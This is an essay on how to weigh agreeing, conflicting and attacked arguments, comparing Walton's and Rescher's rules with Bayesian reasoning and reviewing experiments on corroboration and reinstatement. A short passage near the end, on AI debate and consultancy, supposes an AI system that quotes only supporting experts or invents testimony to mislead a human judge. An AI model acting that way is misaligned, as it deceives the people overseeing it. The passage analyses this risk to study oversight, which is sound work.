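In a 1965 book on argumentation, Russel Windes and Arthur Hastings advised speakers to use as many lines of argument as possible and to give priority to the strongest. Under Walton's strongest-argument rule, however, a speaker gets credit only for the strongest one. Walton borrows an example from the book, in which a speaker gives three reasons to believe that the corn crop is failing in a country called Dullnia: the country is buying corn on the world market, an agricultural expert who went there says the crop is failing, and there is a drought.

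In the probabilistic account, every independent reason counts. Suppose two engineers say that a bridge closed because of a design fault, and each is right 70 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct. Each statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. If the statements are independent given the true cause, the judge can multiply the two ratios to get 5.44. Starting from even odds, her degree of belief in the design fault rises to 0.7 after the first statement and 0.84 after the second. Ten such statements would raise it above 0.999. Under the strongest-argument rule, the conclusion has a value of 0.7 whether one engineer supports it or ten do.

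The program that Walton criticised added two values and subtracted their product, which would give 0.91 for two engineers. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal cite the same formula, known as noisy-OR, as a probabilistic rule that conflicts with Walton's. It gives the probability of an effect when each of several causes could produce it alone, so it does not suit witnesses. For example, adding an engineer who is right only half the time would raise a value of 0.7 to 0.85. His testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the judge's belief.

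Pollock sided with Walton. According to *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), he doubted that independent reasons combine to give a conclusion stronger support, and denied that the greater reliability of two witnesses is an example of this. One way to defend him is to treat the two witnesses' statements as a single linked argument, with the added premise that witnesses like these seldom agree on something false. The second statement then strengthens the case only because of what the judge knows about witnesses.

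Whether two agreeing sources strengthen each other depends on how they are related. If two engineers are bitter rivals who never agree unless someone has paid them both, each one's statement may be good evidence alone, but the two together suggest bribery. Wagner (2013) discusses such cases in *The corroboration paradox*. He reports Pollock's argument that they are so improbable that one may assume two pieces of favourable evidence strengthen each other unless there is reason to think otherwise. A judge who accepts this argument should expect a second witness to help, but the strongest-argument rule does not allow for that.

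### Corroboration and double counting

Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal report that Walton later conceded, in *Evaluating Corroborative Evidence* (Walton and Reed, 2008), that another witness for the same conclusion makes it more plausible, because that witness could have contradicted it and did not. But neither Walton nor Rescher gives a rule for how much a witness adds, or for how the amount depends on her reliability. After this concession, the strongest-argument rule sets only a minimum plausibility. Two engineers at 0.7 give the conclusion a plausibility somewhere between 0.7 and 1, so the judge can't tell whether they outweigh one engineer at 0.8 on the other side.

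It is hard to say how much each agreeing witness adds because agreement seems to have two effects. When independent witnesses agree, each statement supports the conclusion and also makes the other witnesses more credible. Godden (2010), in *Corroborative Evidence*, contrasts this with a suspect's motive and opportunity, which both count against the suspect but don't make each other better evidence.

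Redmayne, a legal scholar, objected that this counts the same evidence twice. If B's statement makes A more credible, then A's statement, now stronger, makes B more credible, which makes A more credible again. The judge could repeat these steps to reach any level of certainty. Godden replied that only new information can justify such an increase in credibility, so the judge may apply it once but not repeat it.

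Suppose each witness has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable witness always tells the truth, and an unreliable one says yes or no at random. The chance that a witness says yes is then 0.75 if yes is the right answer and 0.25 if it is not. Starting from even odds, the judge's belief in yes rises to 0.75 after one witness says yes and to 0.9 after two do. The probability that the first witness is reliable also rises, from 0.5 to 0.6, when the second agrees with her. Godden is therefore right that agreement makes witnesses more credible, but the 0.9 already includes this effect. If the judge recalculated with a 0.6 chance of reliability for each witness, she would get 0.94, which is too high because even this single adjustment counts the agreement twice.

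Godden explains the effect of agreement with an example from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Several unreliable witnesses who have not spoken to each other give similar accounts of a theft. If they were wrong, they would probably be wrong in different ways, so the best explanation of their agreement is that they saw what they describe.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose ten people are equally likely to be the thief, and each witness names the right one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it is 0.4. If a second witness independently names him, the probability rises to 0.8, even though each witness is wrong more often than right. In a debate with only two possible answers, two sources that are both wrong always agree, so their agreement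 is weaker evidence.

### Reports that fit together

Reports can support each other without being identical. Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, examined a version of Bayes' theorem that shows the effect of coherence, meaning how well the reports fit together, as well as the effects of prior belief and reliability. It came from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. For two equally reliable witnesses, the probability that both reports are true is:

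a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²)

Here a₀ is the probability, before anyone speaks, that both reports are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and a₂ that both are false. The ratio x is the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability that she makes it if it is true.

Suppose someone has hidden money in one of ten rooms, each equally likely, and x is 0.25. If both witnesses say room 5, they are either both right or both wrong, so a₀ is 0.1, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 0.9. The probability that the money is in room 5 is then 0.64. Now suppose one witness says the money is in rooms 1 to 5, and the other says rooms 5 to 9. If both are right, it must be in room 5, but now a₁ is 0.8 and a₂ is 0.1, so the probability is only 0.33. The probability is higher in the first case because both witnesses must be wrong if the money is elsewhere, while in the second case usually only one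 must be. Under Rescher's conjunction rule, the two reports together are as plausible as the less plausible one in both cases.

Harris and Hahn concluded that people are sensitive to all the factors that should matter when they judge a set of testimonies. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal (2014), in *Coherence and argument structure*, add that the participants rated an argument as stronger when more witnesses agreed, even though the witnesses were all equally reliable. This is evidence against a rule that counts only the best witness. But no participant judged witnesses who totally disagreed, the situation Rescher and Walton thought plausible reasoning suited best.

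### Rescher's procedure for contradictions

In Rescher's procedure for contradictory sources, the judge takes all the claims and forms every set whose claims can all be true together, but which would become contradictory if she added any other claim. She keeps the set that preserves the most plausible claims and accepts what follows from it. If several sets are equally good, she accepts only what follows from each of them.

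Suppose three people make these claims about another bridge:

- An inspector says that the girders have severe corrosion (0.8).
- A clerk says that the county closes every bridge with severe corrosion (0.6).
- A driver says that the bridge is open (0.4).

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three, so the largest consistent subsets are the three pairs. The judge keeps the inspector's and the clerk's claims, drops the driver's, and concludes that the bridge is closed. A probabilistic judge would agree. If she treats the three values as independent probabilities and then rules out the case in which all three claims are true, the probability that the bridge is open falls from 0.4 to 0.26.

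The two accounts can give different answers when several weaker sources oppose a stronger one. Suppose two independent sources with a reliability of 0.7 say yes, and one with a reliability of 0.8 says no. One consistent subset contains the two yes claims and the other contains the no claim. The ranking favours no because the no claim is the most plausible, and adding more yes sources at 0.7 would not change this. On the probabilistic account, the two yes sources have a combined likelihood ratio of 5.44, and the no source has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the other direction. Starting from even odds, the odds on yes become 5.44/4 = 1.36, or a probability of 0.58. A third yes source at 0.7 would raise this probability to 0.76.

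Rescher could reply that one can't calculate likelihood ratios from his values because they are only grades. In that case, the grades also don't determine which answer is more probable. If the top source is right 99 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the probability of no is about 0.98. If the figures are 80 and 70 per cent, yes is more probable. A judge who always sides with the highest-graded source is in effect assuming, perhaps without evidence, that the gap between grades is large.

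### Whether probability can handle contradictory experts

In 1982, Woods and Walton argued that probability theory works for expert testimony only when the experts agree. As Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal explain the objection, a judge who hears one expert assert B and another deny it has to find the probability of her conclusion given "B and not B". That means dividing by the probability of the contradiction, which is 0, so the result is undefined.

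The reply is that the judge's evidence consists of what the experts said, not the contradiction "B and not B". One expert can easily say B while the other says not B. If the first expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, the chance of hearing these two statements is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if B is true, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if B is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.71, so a judge who started at 0.5 moves to 0.63. If both experts are right 80 per cent of the time, the two chances are equal and she stays at 0.5.

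The objection does hold for experts the judge thinks can never be wrong. If she gives each a reliability of 1, she gives their disagreeing a probability of 0, so when they do disagree, she has to divide by 0. But Rescher's system has the same restriction, since two claims with a plausibility of 1 must be compatible.

A judge can also learn how reliable the experts are from their disagreement. In the earlier example, each witness had a 0.5 chance of always telling the truth and otherwise answered at random. If one says yes and the other says no, they can't both be reliable, and each witness's chance of being reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

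A probabilistic judge who has heard two good experts disagree may be at 0.5, and so may a judge who has heard nothing. A defender of plausible reasoning might object that 0.5 is therefore a poor summary of the dispute, whereas Rescher's judge can record the difference by giving both experts' claims a high rank. But the difference does affect how probabilistic judges respond to new information. If the judge who heard both experts learns that the one who said no was guessing, she moves from 0.5 to 0.8, while a judge who had heard neither would stay at 0.5.

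### An experiment on the two accounts

Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal tested people on cases of agreement and contradiction, in what they believed was the first experiment to compare the two accounts. They gave 289 undergraduates from four Colombian universities two stories each, one about a road accident and one about a burglary. In the accident story, a bus from either the Green or the Red company drives away at night. Witness A says the bus was green. In a vision test under similar conditions, A identifies the colour correctly 16 times out of 20, and witness B does so 15 times out of 20.

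In the convergent version, A and B are strangers who both saw the bus. A says it was green, and B says either that it was green or that it was red. In the version that Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal call corroboration, only A claims to have seen the crime, and B either confirms or denies that A was near the scene. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal also varied the witnesses' reliability. In the low-reliability versions, the witnesses were right 13 and 12 times out of 20. For the accident, participants gave a number from 0 (completely sure the bus was not green) to 100 (completely sure it was).

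Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal derived the probabilistic predictions from a Bayesian network for each of the eight conditions, which is a diagram of which claims depend on which, with a probability for each link. In the convergent conditions, their figures match the odds form of Bayes' theorem with even prior odds. For example, reliable witnesses who agree have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 3 = 12, which gives a probability of 0.92. In the corroboration conditions, the figures match a calculation in which A's reliability equals her test score of 0.8 if she was there and 0.5 if she was not. If B confirms her presence with a reliability of 0.75, this gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.73.

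For plausible reasoning, they predicted the reliability of the weaker witness when B confirmed A's presence. In the convergent conditions, they predicted at least the reliability of the stronger witness, whether or not the two agreed. When B denied A's presence, their prediction was 1 minus B's reliability. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1:

| Structure | Reports | Reliability | Average rating | Bayesian prediction | Plausible reasoning |
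|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Agree | High | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Corroboration | Agree | Low | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Corroboration | Contradict | High | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Corroboration | Contradict | Low | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Convergent | Agree | High | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Convergent | Agree | Low | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 to 1 |
| Convergent | Contradict | High | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.8 to 1 |
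| Convergent | Contradict | Low | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 to 1 |

The Bayesian predictions are off by 0.06 on average, and the plausible-reasoning predictions by 0.12, even if any rating within a predicted range counts as exactly right. Agreement also raised ratings more in the convergent conditions than in the corroboration conditions, as the Bayesian networks predict, though this interaction was small. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal concluded that the Bayesian account describes people better, and that people don't use anything like the minimum or maximum rule. When B confirmed A's presence, ratings were below even the weaker witness's reliability. In the convergent conditions, no average was above the stronger witness's reliability.

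Much of the Bayesian account's advantage comes from the two conditions in which B denies that A was there. The plausible-reasoning predictions for these, 0.25 and 0.40, assume that the values of a claim and its negation add up to 1, which Rescher's fifth condition rejects. Without the two denial conditions, both sets of predictions are off by about 0.08. The plausible-reasoning predictions are still less impressive, because four of the remaining six are wide ranges, which are easier to hit.

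The rating scale also suits probability better than plausibility. It runs from "not green" to "green", so a participant who found both claims highly plausible could not report that. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal acknowledge a similar problem, which is that defenders of the theory of plausible reasoning can always call a numerical version of it a caricature because the theory is underspecified.

### Whether people average

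The experiment also raises a problem for the Bayesian account. Two independent witnesses who agree should be more convincing than the better one alone, but participants gave the reliable pair 0.74, even though the better witness was right 80 per cent of the time. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal attribute this to conservatism, people's well-known tendency to change their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires.

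People may instead average the witnesses' reports, counting a witness who is 0.75 reliable and says red as 0.25 for green. The average is then 0.775 for two reliable witnesses who agree, 0.625 for two less reliable ones who agree, and 0.525 for either pair if they disagree. In the corroboration conditions, the predictions from averaging have a mean error of 0.06, as good as the Bayesian ones. Averaging also explains why a second witness who agreed did not push ratings above the first one's reliability.

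However, simple averaging does not explain why the structure of the argument mattered. Participants gave a rating of 0.74 when two reliable witnesses both saw a green bus, but 0.65 when the second only confirmed that the first was there. The Bayesian account predicts a difference in this direction, and it fits the ratings much better when Costello and Watts's noise model is added. An error rate of 0.2 moves every prediction 40 per cent of the way towards 0.5, which reduces the average error to about 0.02. With the same kind of adjustment, the averaging predictions still have an average error of at least about 0.05. This better fit favours the Bayesian account only slightly, because the error rate of 0.2 was estimated from the ratings it is supposed to explain.

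Harris and Hahn's results also count against simple averaging, because adding another witness of equal reliability leaves an average unchanged. But people might include their own starting opinion in the average. With a starting opinion of 0.5, one witness at 0.7 gives an average of 0.6, two give 0.63, and more witnesses bring it closer to 0.7 but never above it. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants one witness and others two or more, then checking whether ratings ever rise above the reliability of a single witness. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal had no condition with a single witness.

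In the journal *Crítica*, Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal also summarise the direction of results on everyday arguments, but give no ratings. People tended to rate convergent arguments as weaker than their strongest premise and linked arguments as stronger than their weakest premise, the reverse of what the maximum and minimum rules require.

Averaging predicts this pattern, since an average lies between the lowest and highest values. The Bayesian account also allows it, because a strong premise can be weak evidence and the conclusion of a linked argument may have support from elsewhere. Rescher's consequence condition allows it for linked arguments, since it sets only a minimum. The results therefore count against Walton's exact rules but do not show which rule people use instead.

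A replication would help, especially one with a rating scale on which both sides can score highly. *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* describes a related experiment, but it tests the Bayesian account against a different alternative. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as who sent it. Participants judged how far a fictional character should believe a claim, and both argument quality and source reliability affected their judgments, regardless of how much thought the character gave the claim.

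### Sources that only seem independent

All the calculations that treat agreement between sources as added support assume that the sources are independent. Godden makes the same point in terms of explanation. If the witnesses may have influenced each other, that could explain their agreement just as well as the truth of what they say. But *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* reports that people who had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads gave too much weight to redundant testimony, and even treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed.

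A small doubt about independence can change a verdict. In the example with two sources for yes at 0.7 and one for no at 0.8, yes had a probability of 0.58. Suppose there is a chance c that the second source for yes simply repeats the first. The likelihood ratio of their two statements is then:

(0.7c + 0.49(1 − c)) / (0.3c + 0.09(1 − c))

If c is 0, this is 5.44, as before. If c is 0.5, it falls to 3.05, and the probability of yes is 0.43. The verdict changes from yes to no once c rises above about 0.21. A judge who suspects copying may therefore have good probabilistic reasons to reach the same verdict as Rescher's ranking.

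Checking whether the evidence fits together is not always a reliable way to detect errors in it. Trpin and Justin simulated agents that treated a drop in coherence as a sign of faulty evidence. This could make their beliefs more accurate when the errors in the evidence were random, but it tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. Biased reports can fit together very well, so the report that doesn't fit may be the true one.

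A judge faces this risk when one AI system supplies all the evidence, as in consultancy. Suppose ten engineers have independently given an opinion on why a bridge closed, each with a 0.7 chance of being right, and the system quotes two who support its answer. If the judge treats them as the only two engineers anyone asked, her probability that the answer is right rises from 0.5 to 0.84. But even if the answer is wrong, there is a 0.85 chance that at least two of the ten support it. If the system would quote two supporters whenever it could find them, the quotations have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.18, and her probability should rise to just 0.54. Looking only at the strongest source doesn't protect her, because the system can search for the most impressive engineer who agrees with it.

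The system might also invent testimony. If there is a 0.2 chance that it would make up whatever testimony would support its answer, then the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5 however many witnesses it quotes, and a judge who starts at 0.5 should never go above 0.83. Michael and colleagues' verified quotations prevent invention but not selective quotation. In a debate, the opponent can counter selective quotation by telling the judge what the other eight engineers said.

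The judge may still be misled when the debaters agree. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model, which would share any factual errors learned in training. If both copies accept a false claim about the bridge, the judge may take their agreement as confirmation, although the second copy adds almost no evidence.

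## How an objection weakens an argument

An opponent without a better expert can still attack an argument by supporting the opposite conclusion or by discrediting the expert it relies on. Suppose debater B has cited the retired engineer who blames the bridge's design. Debater A could produce a photograph of a girder that has rusted through, which suggests that corrosion was to blame but doesn't discredit the engineer. Or she could show that he has a grudge against the firm that designed the bridge. The grudge isn't evidence of corrosion, but it makes his word a poor reason to believe in a design fault.

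Pollock called objections of the first kind rebutting defeaters, or rebuttals, and those of the second kind undercutting defeaters, or undercutters. In his best-known example, an object looks red to someone, who concludes that it is red. If a trustworthy friend tells her that it is white, she has a rebuttal. If she learns that a red light is shining on it, she has an undercutter, because a white object would also look red under that light. The light gives her no reason to think the object isn't red, since red objects look red under it too.

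A single fact can both undercut an argument and rebut it. Walton discusses a driver who stops at a filling station because his fuel gauge reads nearly empty and he has no reason to think it is broken. A broken gauge would undercut his argument. If he remembered filling the tank an hour ago, that would rebut the argument, but it would also make him suspect the gauge.

An opponent can also deny a premise, for example by claiming that the inspection report is a forgery. Like an undercutter, a successful attack on a premise removes a reason for the conclusion without giving a reason against it. A judge who accepts either kind of objection should return to what she thought before she heard the argument, while a rebuttal can leave her less convinced of the conclusion than she was then.

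### Walton's schemes and their critical questions

Walton's account of objections starts with argumentation schemes, which are patterns of everyday argument such as the argument from a sign or from popular opinion. Hahn and Hornikx report that classifications range from three schemes to more than sixty. Since Arthur Hastings's work in 1962, theorists have attached a list of critical questions to each scheme. Under the scheme for expert opinion, if an expert in a field asserts a claim in that field, one may plausibly take the claim to be true. Walton lists six critical questions for this scheme.

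In the simplest version of the theory, the argument stands as a presumption until someone asks one of these questions. Its force is then suspended, and the speaker has to give a satisfactory answer to restore it. Carneades, a computational model that Gordon and colleagues published in 2007, is more selective. It treats some questions as premises that the speaker must support from the start, some as assumptions that hold until someone questions them, and some as exceptions that the challenger has to back with evidence:

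| Critical question | Applied to the engineer | Who has to act in Carneades |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is he as an expert? | Was he a competent engineer? | The speaker, once someone asks |
| Field: is he an expert in the right field? | Did he work on bridges or on drains? | The speaker, from the start |
| Opinion: what did he say that implies the claim? | Did he blame the design or only call it old? | The speaker, from the start |
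| Trustworthiness: is he personally reliable? | Does he have a grudge against the designers? | The challenger, with evidence |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | What do his former colleagues say? | The challenger, with evidence |
| Backup evidence: does he have evidence for it? | Has he seen the files? | The speaker, once someone asks |

Gordon and colleagues place the burden of proof on whichever side has better access to the evidence. They make trustworthiness an exception, which puts the burden on the challenger, because a challenger can point to one lie the engineer told, while the speaker could hardly prove that the engineer had never lied.

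The list of questions has no natural end. The six have sub-questions, such as whether the expert has published in the field or whether someone quoting him left out an important qualification. Hahn and Hornikx add the question of whether anybody had drugged him without his knowledge. Walton and his co-authors ask, but do not settle, whether a person who has received good answers to all six questions must then accept the claim.

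It is also unclear how to combine a good answer to one question with a middling answer to another. Most of the questions have answers that come in degrees, since an expert can be slightly biased, but Carneades only classifies a claim as acceptable or not. When arguments conflict, someone outside the model has to rank them. An irrelevant remark should not suspend an argument, but ruling such remarks out requires a way to judge how strong an objection is, which was the original problem.

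### Objections as changes in the likelihood ratio

On the probabilistic account, a rebuttal is new evidence with its own likelihood ratio, while an undercutter changes the likelihood ratio of an argument the judge has already heard. Hahn and Hornikx illustrate this with a wet lawn. The probability of rain is 0.1, as is the probability that somebody turned on the sprinkler. Seeing that the lawn is wet raises the probability of rain to 0.49. Learning that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 0.11, close to its original value, because the sprinkler would have wetted the lawn anyway.

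In a second version of the example, the lawn is nearly always wet, whatever the weather. The probability of rain given a wet lawn is then only 0.11, and learning about the sprinkler does not change it, because an undercutter can only remove force that the argument already had.

Hahn, Oaksford and Harris applied this treatment to expert opinion in 2013, using a Bayesian network that Hahn and Hornikx later described. The network has one variable for the hypothesis and one for the expert's report about it, which corresponds to the opinion question. The expertise and field questions share a variable, because a source is a credible expert only if their expertise is in the relevant field. Trustworthiness and the underlying evidence have a variable each. Reports from other experts are further variables, with their own links to the hypothesis.

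A smaller network shows how an objection works. Suppose the judge of the bridge debate starts at 0.5 and thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the engineer is biased and a 0.8 chance that he knows the facts. If he is biased, he blames the design with a probability of 0.9 whatever the truth. If he is unbiased and knows the facts, he blames the design with a probability of 0.9 when it was at fault and 0.1 when it was not. If he is unbiased but doesn't know, he blames it half the time. When the design was at fault, the probability that he says so is

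0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.84

The same calculation for corrosion, with 0.1 in place of the second 0.9, gives 0.36. Each objection changes one of the numbers that go into these sums:

| What the judge thinks of the engineer | Chance of his report if design fault | Chance of his report if corrosion | Likelihood ratio | Belief in design fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection yet | 0.84 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
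| Chance that he knows falls to 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance of bias rises to 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Both objections | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| He is certainly unbiased | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.56 | 0.82 |

Neither objection makes a design fault less likely than it was before the engineer spoke. Together, the objections weaken the argument by less than the sum of their separate effects, because if the engineer is biased, what he knows no longer matters. A judge who deducted a fixed amount for each objection would penalize B too much.

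The last row shows where this treatment differs most from the idea of suspension. If A asks about bias and B proves that the engineer has none, the judge's belief rises from 0.70 before the question to 0.82, because she had already allowed for some chance of bias and the answer removes it. If the answer only restored the argument's force, her belief would return to 0.70, and B would gain nothing from being asked.

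### What the translation keeps and loses

Hahn and Hornikx would keep the schemes. They think the lists of questions record what is worth checking in an argument, and that probability theory adds the missing way to work out how much each doubt should weaken the conclusion. Probability theory also shows why some questions stop mattering once others are answered. An engineer's qualifications are evidence that he is an expert, so a judge who already knows that he is one learns nothing further about the bridge from his degree. The judge can also allow for questions nobody has thought of, without listing them, by leaving some probability that the engineer is wrong for other reasons.

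The network no longer shows who owes an answer to an objection. The chance of bias is 0.25 whether or not A has mentioned it. Hahn and Hornikx regard this as an improvement, because someone weighing expert testimony on her own has no opponent to raise questions, and she should still consider bias if it bears on the truth of the claim. They doubt that the legal notion of a burden of proof, which also serves as a rule for deciding close cases, belongs in a theory about what to believe.

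Their argument is convincing for a person thinking alone, but a debate judge depends on people who know more than she does. With a rule about who must answer, the debaters know what to present to her. The network only helps her work out what she should believe once they have presented it. Using it also takes her a good deal of work, since even the small example above has seven probabilities.

*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) offers some evidence that people's judgements nevertheless resemble the network's output. In two experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it. Their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the predictions of a Bayesian network that included expertise and trustworthiness. But as with the earlier tests of source reliability, a theory built on Walton's questions would predict effects in the same direction,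 so only the sizes of the effects could favour the network.

Hahn and Hornikx cite studies by Hoeken and colleagues, among others, as evidence that better arguments usually persuade people more. This more general finding also does not show how people judge arguments. Untrained readers could tell better arguments from worse ones by asking themselves something like Walton's questions, by estimating likelihood ratios, or by using a rough sense of quality that involves neither.

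### Whether an argument recovers

Experiments on attack and defence are more informative because the accounts disagree there. Most of these experiments use a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which considers only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argument is "in" if every argument attacking it is "out", and "out" if at least one argument attacking it is "in". Suppose B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is in, B is out, and A is in. In this model, A is exactly as acceptable as if nothing had attacked it.

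Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this prediction on people. Twenty participants read six sets of arguments such as this one:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Alex's battery was changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

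Participants rated the conclusion of A on a seven-point scale, from "certainly false" to "certainly true", after reading A alone and again after each addition. Confidence fell after B and rose after C, but not to its original level.

That experiment had only twenty participants, but Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found a similar result in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They repeated the experiment online with 130 volunteers, of whom 103 finished. Each participant rated four sets of arguments drawn from a pool of eight. The average rating fell from 5.61 for the first argument alone to 5.21 after the attack and the defence, a modest but statistically clear drop.

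This counts against the view that a defeated objection has no lasting effect, and so against the simple version of suspension as a description of how people reason. It fits the probabilistic account fairly well. Before anyone mentions the battery, a reader might give a 0.01 chance that Alex has a new one. After the objection and the defence, she might raise that to 0.1, because the objection suggested the possibility and the defence did not fully rule it out. Alex could have fitted the battery himself while the garage was closed.

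Rahwan and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Participants can think of plenty of objections to the first argument but set them aside for the sake of the experiment. Once the experimenter raises an objection, participants feel free to use their own. Prakken and de Winter propose a variant, in which one objection makes people think others are likely.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested both ideas with two more groups of 130 people. One group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection came as a surprise. Their ratings were similar to those of people who had read the arguments in sequence, which makes it less likely that the order of presentation causes the loss. The other group first read general rules for each case, for instance that a closed garage cannot change a battery. Their ratings were higher overall, but the first argument's rating still did not fully recover.

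That last result is also hard to explain probabilistically. One of the rules said that a car's battery cannot be changed when the garage is closed, with no exception for people who change it at home. A reader who believed the rules knew from the start that the battery might be changed, then learned that it could not be, so she should have ended up slightly more confident than she began. Perhaps readers did not believe the rules, which are plainly false of real cars. If they did, they may trust an argument less just because someone attacked it.

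In several graded versions of Dung's framework, an argument that nobody has attacked always ranks above one that has survived an attack, and some of their designers cite Rahwan and colleagues in support. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that the data support at most a preference for unattacked arguments. The experiments compared one attacker with none, so they cannot show that two attackers weaken an argument more than one does. Participants may also have understood the examples differently from the experimenters. If the new battery is as good a reason to doubt that the garage was closed as the closed garage is to doubt that the battery is new, then B and C attack each other, and Dung's most cautious rule accepts none of the three arguments.

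All these attacks deny a premise. Rahwan and colleagues call them undercutting, but none breaks the link between premise and conclusion the way the red light does, and none argues directly for the opposite conclusion. These attacks therefore don't show whether people recover from Pollock's two kinds of objection in the same way.

Rahwan and colleagues also tested two defences that contradict each other. In one example, the argument is that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying. The objection is that Cody is a bird, and the two defences are that he is a rabbit and that he is a cat. Under Dung's cautious rule, a judge accepts none of these claims, because each defence attacks the other, while under a bolder rule she accepts that Cody cannot fly away, since this follows whichever defence is right. The two defences restored participants' confidence about as much as a single defence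 did. A probabilistic judge would also regain confidence. If she gives 0.5 to rabbit, 0.4 to cat and 0.1 to bird, she can be 0.9 sure that Cody is not a bird. Rescher's judge would do the same, since she accepts what follows from each of the equally good sets of claims.

### How readers see the objections in a dialogue

The examples about car batteries and cats have three parts each. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) used two longer dialogues about flu vaccination, each with five steps, and collected 40 usable responses to each from 69 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale or chose "don't know". They also said whether each statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones.

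Many participants did not recognise the objections that the experimenters had written. In the first dialogue, one speaker says that the vaccine causes flu, and the other replies that it only has side effects that people mistake for flu. Of the 40 participants, 21 called the reply a reason against the earlier statement, 9 called it a reason for it, 8 said that the two were related but couldn't say how, and 2 saw no relation. Only 7 identified every intended objection at all five steps. Confusion about the task probably explains some of this, as Polberg and Hunter acknowledge, but the results still suggest that a judge may fail to count an objection against an argument because she hasn't recognised it as an objection.

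Two kinds of probabilistic argument graph are meant to capture such results. In the constellation approach, the probabilities concern which attacks a person recognises. Considering only the two statements about whether the vaccine causes flu, one could assign a 21/40 chance that a new reader sees the attack. In the epistemic approach, the attacks are fixed and each argument receives a degree of belief. Conditions limit which combinations of beliefs are acceptable but, unlike Bayes' theorem, do not determine what each belief should be. Under one such condition, someone who believes an objection to a degree above 0.5 should not believe the argument it attacks to a degree above 0.5.

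Polberg and Hunter concluded that the graded approaches describe people better than Dung's three verdicts of accepted, rejected and undecided. Most participants used at least four levels of agreement over a dialogue. They also tended to satisfy the looser conditions about conflicting arguments, but believed attacked statements more than a stricter condition permits. Under that condition, someone who believes an objection to degree 0.7 can believe the argument it attacks to degree 0.3 at most. One participant agreed both that hospital staff don't need flu shots and that the shots would benefit them, because the participant thought staff should be free to choose. Holding both beliefs is reasonable, and it suggests that the shots' benefit was only a partial objection to the claim that staff don't need them.

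But the evidence for grading is weaker than it looks. A seven-level scale encourages graded answers, even from people who think in terms of accepting and rejecting. The looser conditions are easier to satisfy by definition, so their higher success rate is unsurprising. Dung's rules also failed partly for a reason unrelated to degrees. They require a person who rejects a statement to accept some objection to it, but participants often rejected statements because of things they knew and had not mentioned. A graph that included those unstated objections might have done better, with or without probabilities.

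Participants also separated the force of an objection from its truth. They most often gave the label "good reason" to statements they strongly agreed with, but they also gave it fairly often to statements they strongly disagreed with. A judge may therefore give little weight to an objection they think would be devastating if it were true.

### When an objection goes unanswered

The accounts differ on how a debate judge should treat an objection from A that B never answers. Suppose A asks whether the engineer is biased but offers no evidence that he is, and B doesn't respond. If every critical question suspends an argument, the engineer's testimony counts for nothing, and A wins with any argument that remains undefeated. In Carneades, the testimony still counts, because A had to supply evidence of bias. If A had instead asked what evidence the engineer had, B would have lost the testimony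 by not answering.

On the probabilistic account, a bare question gives the judge no information about the engineer, but B's failure to answer it may. Suppose the probability that B would leave the question unanswered is 0.2 if the engineer is impartial and 0.9 if he is biased. B's silence then raises the probability of bias from 0.25 to 0.6 and lowers the likelihood ratio of the testimony from 2.33 to 1.42. If A's argument about corrosion has a likelihood ratio of 2 in the other direction, the probability of a design fault falls from 0.54 to 0.41, and A now has the stronger case.

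This recovers part of what the translation seemed to lose. Silence is strongest as evidence when it comes from the side that could easily have answered, and Gordon and colleagues assign the burden to that side. But the judge must consider why B was silent. If B had used up his word limit, he would have been silent whether or not he had an answer, and the probability should stay at 0.54.

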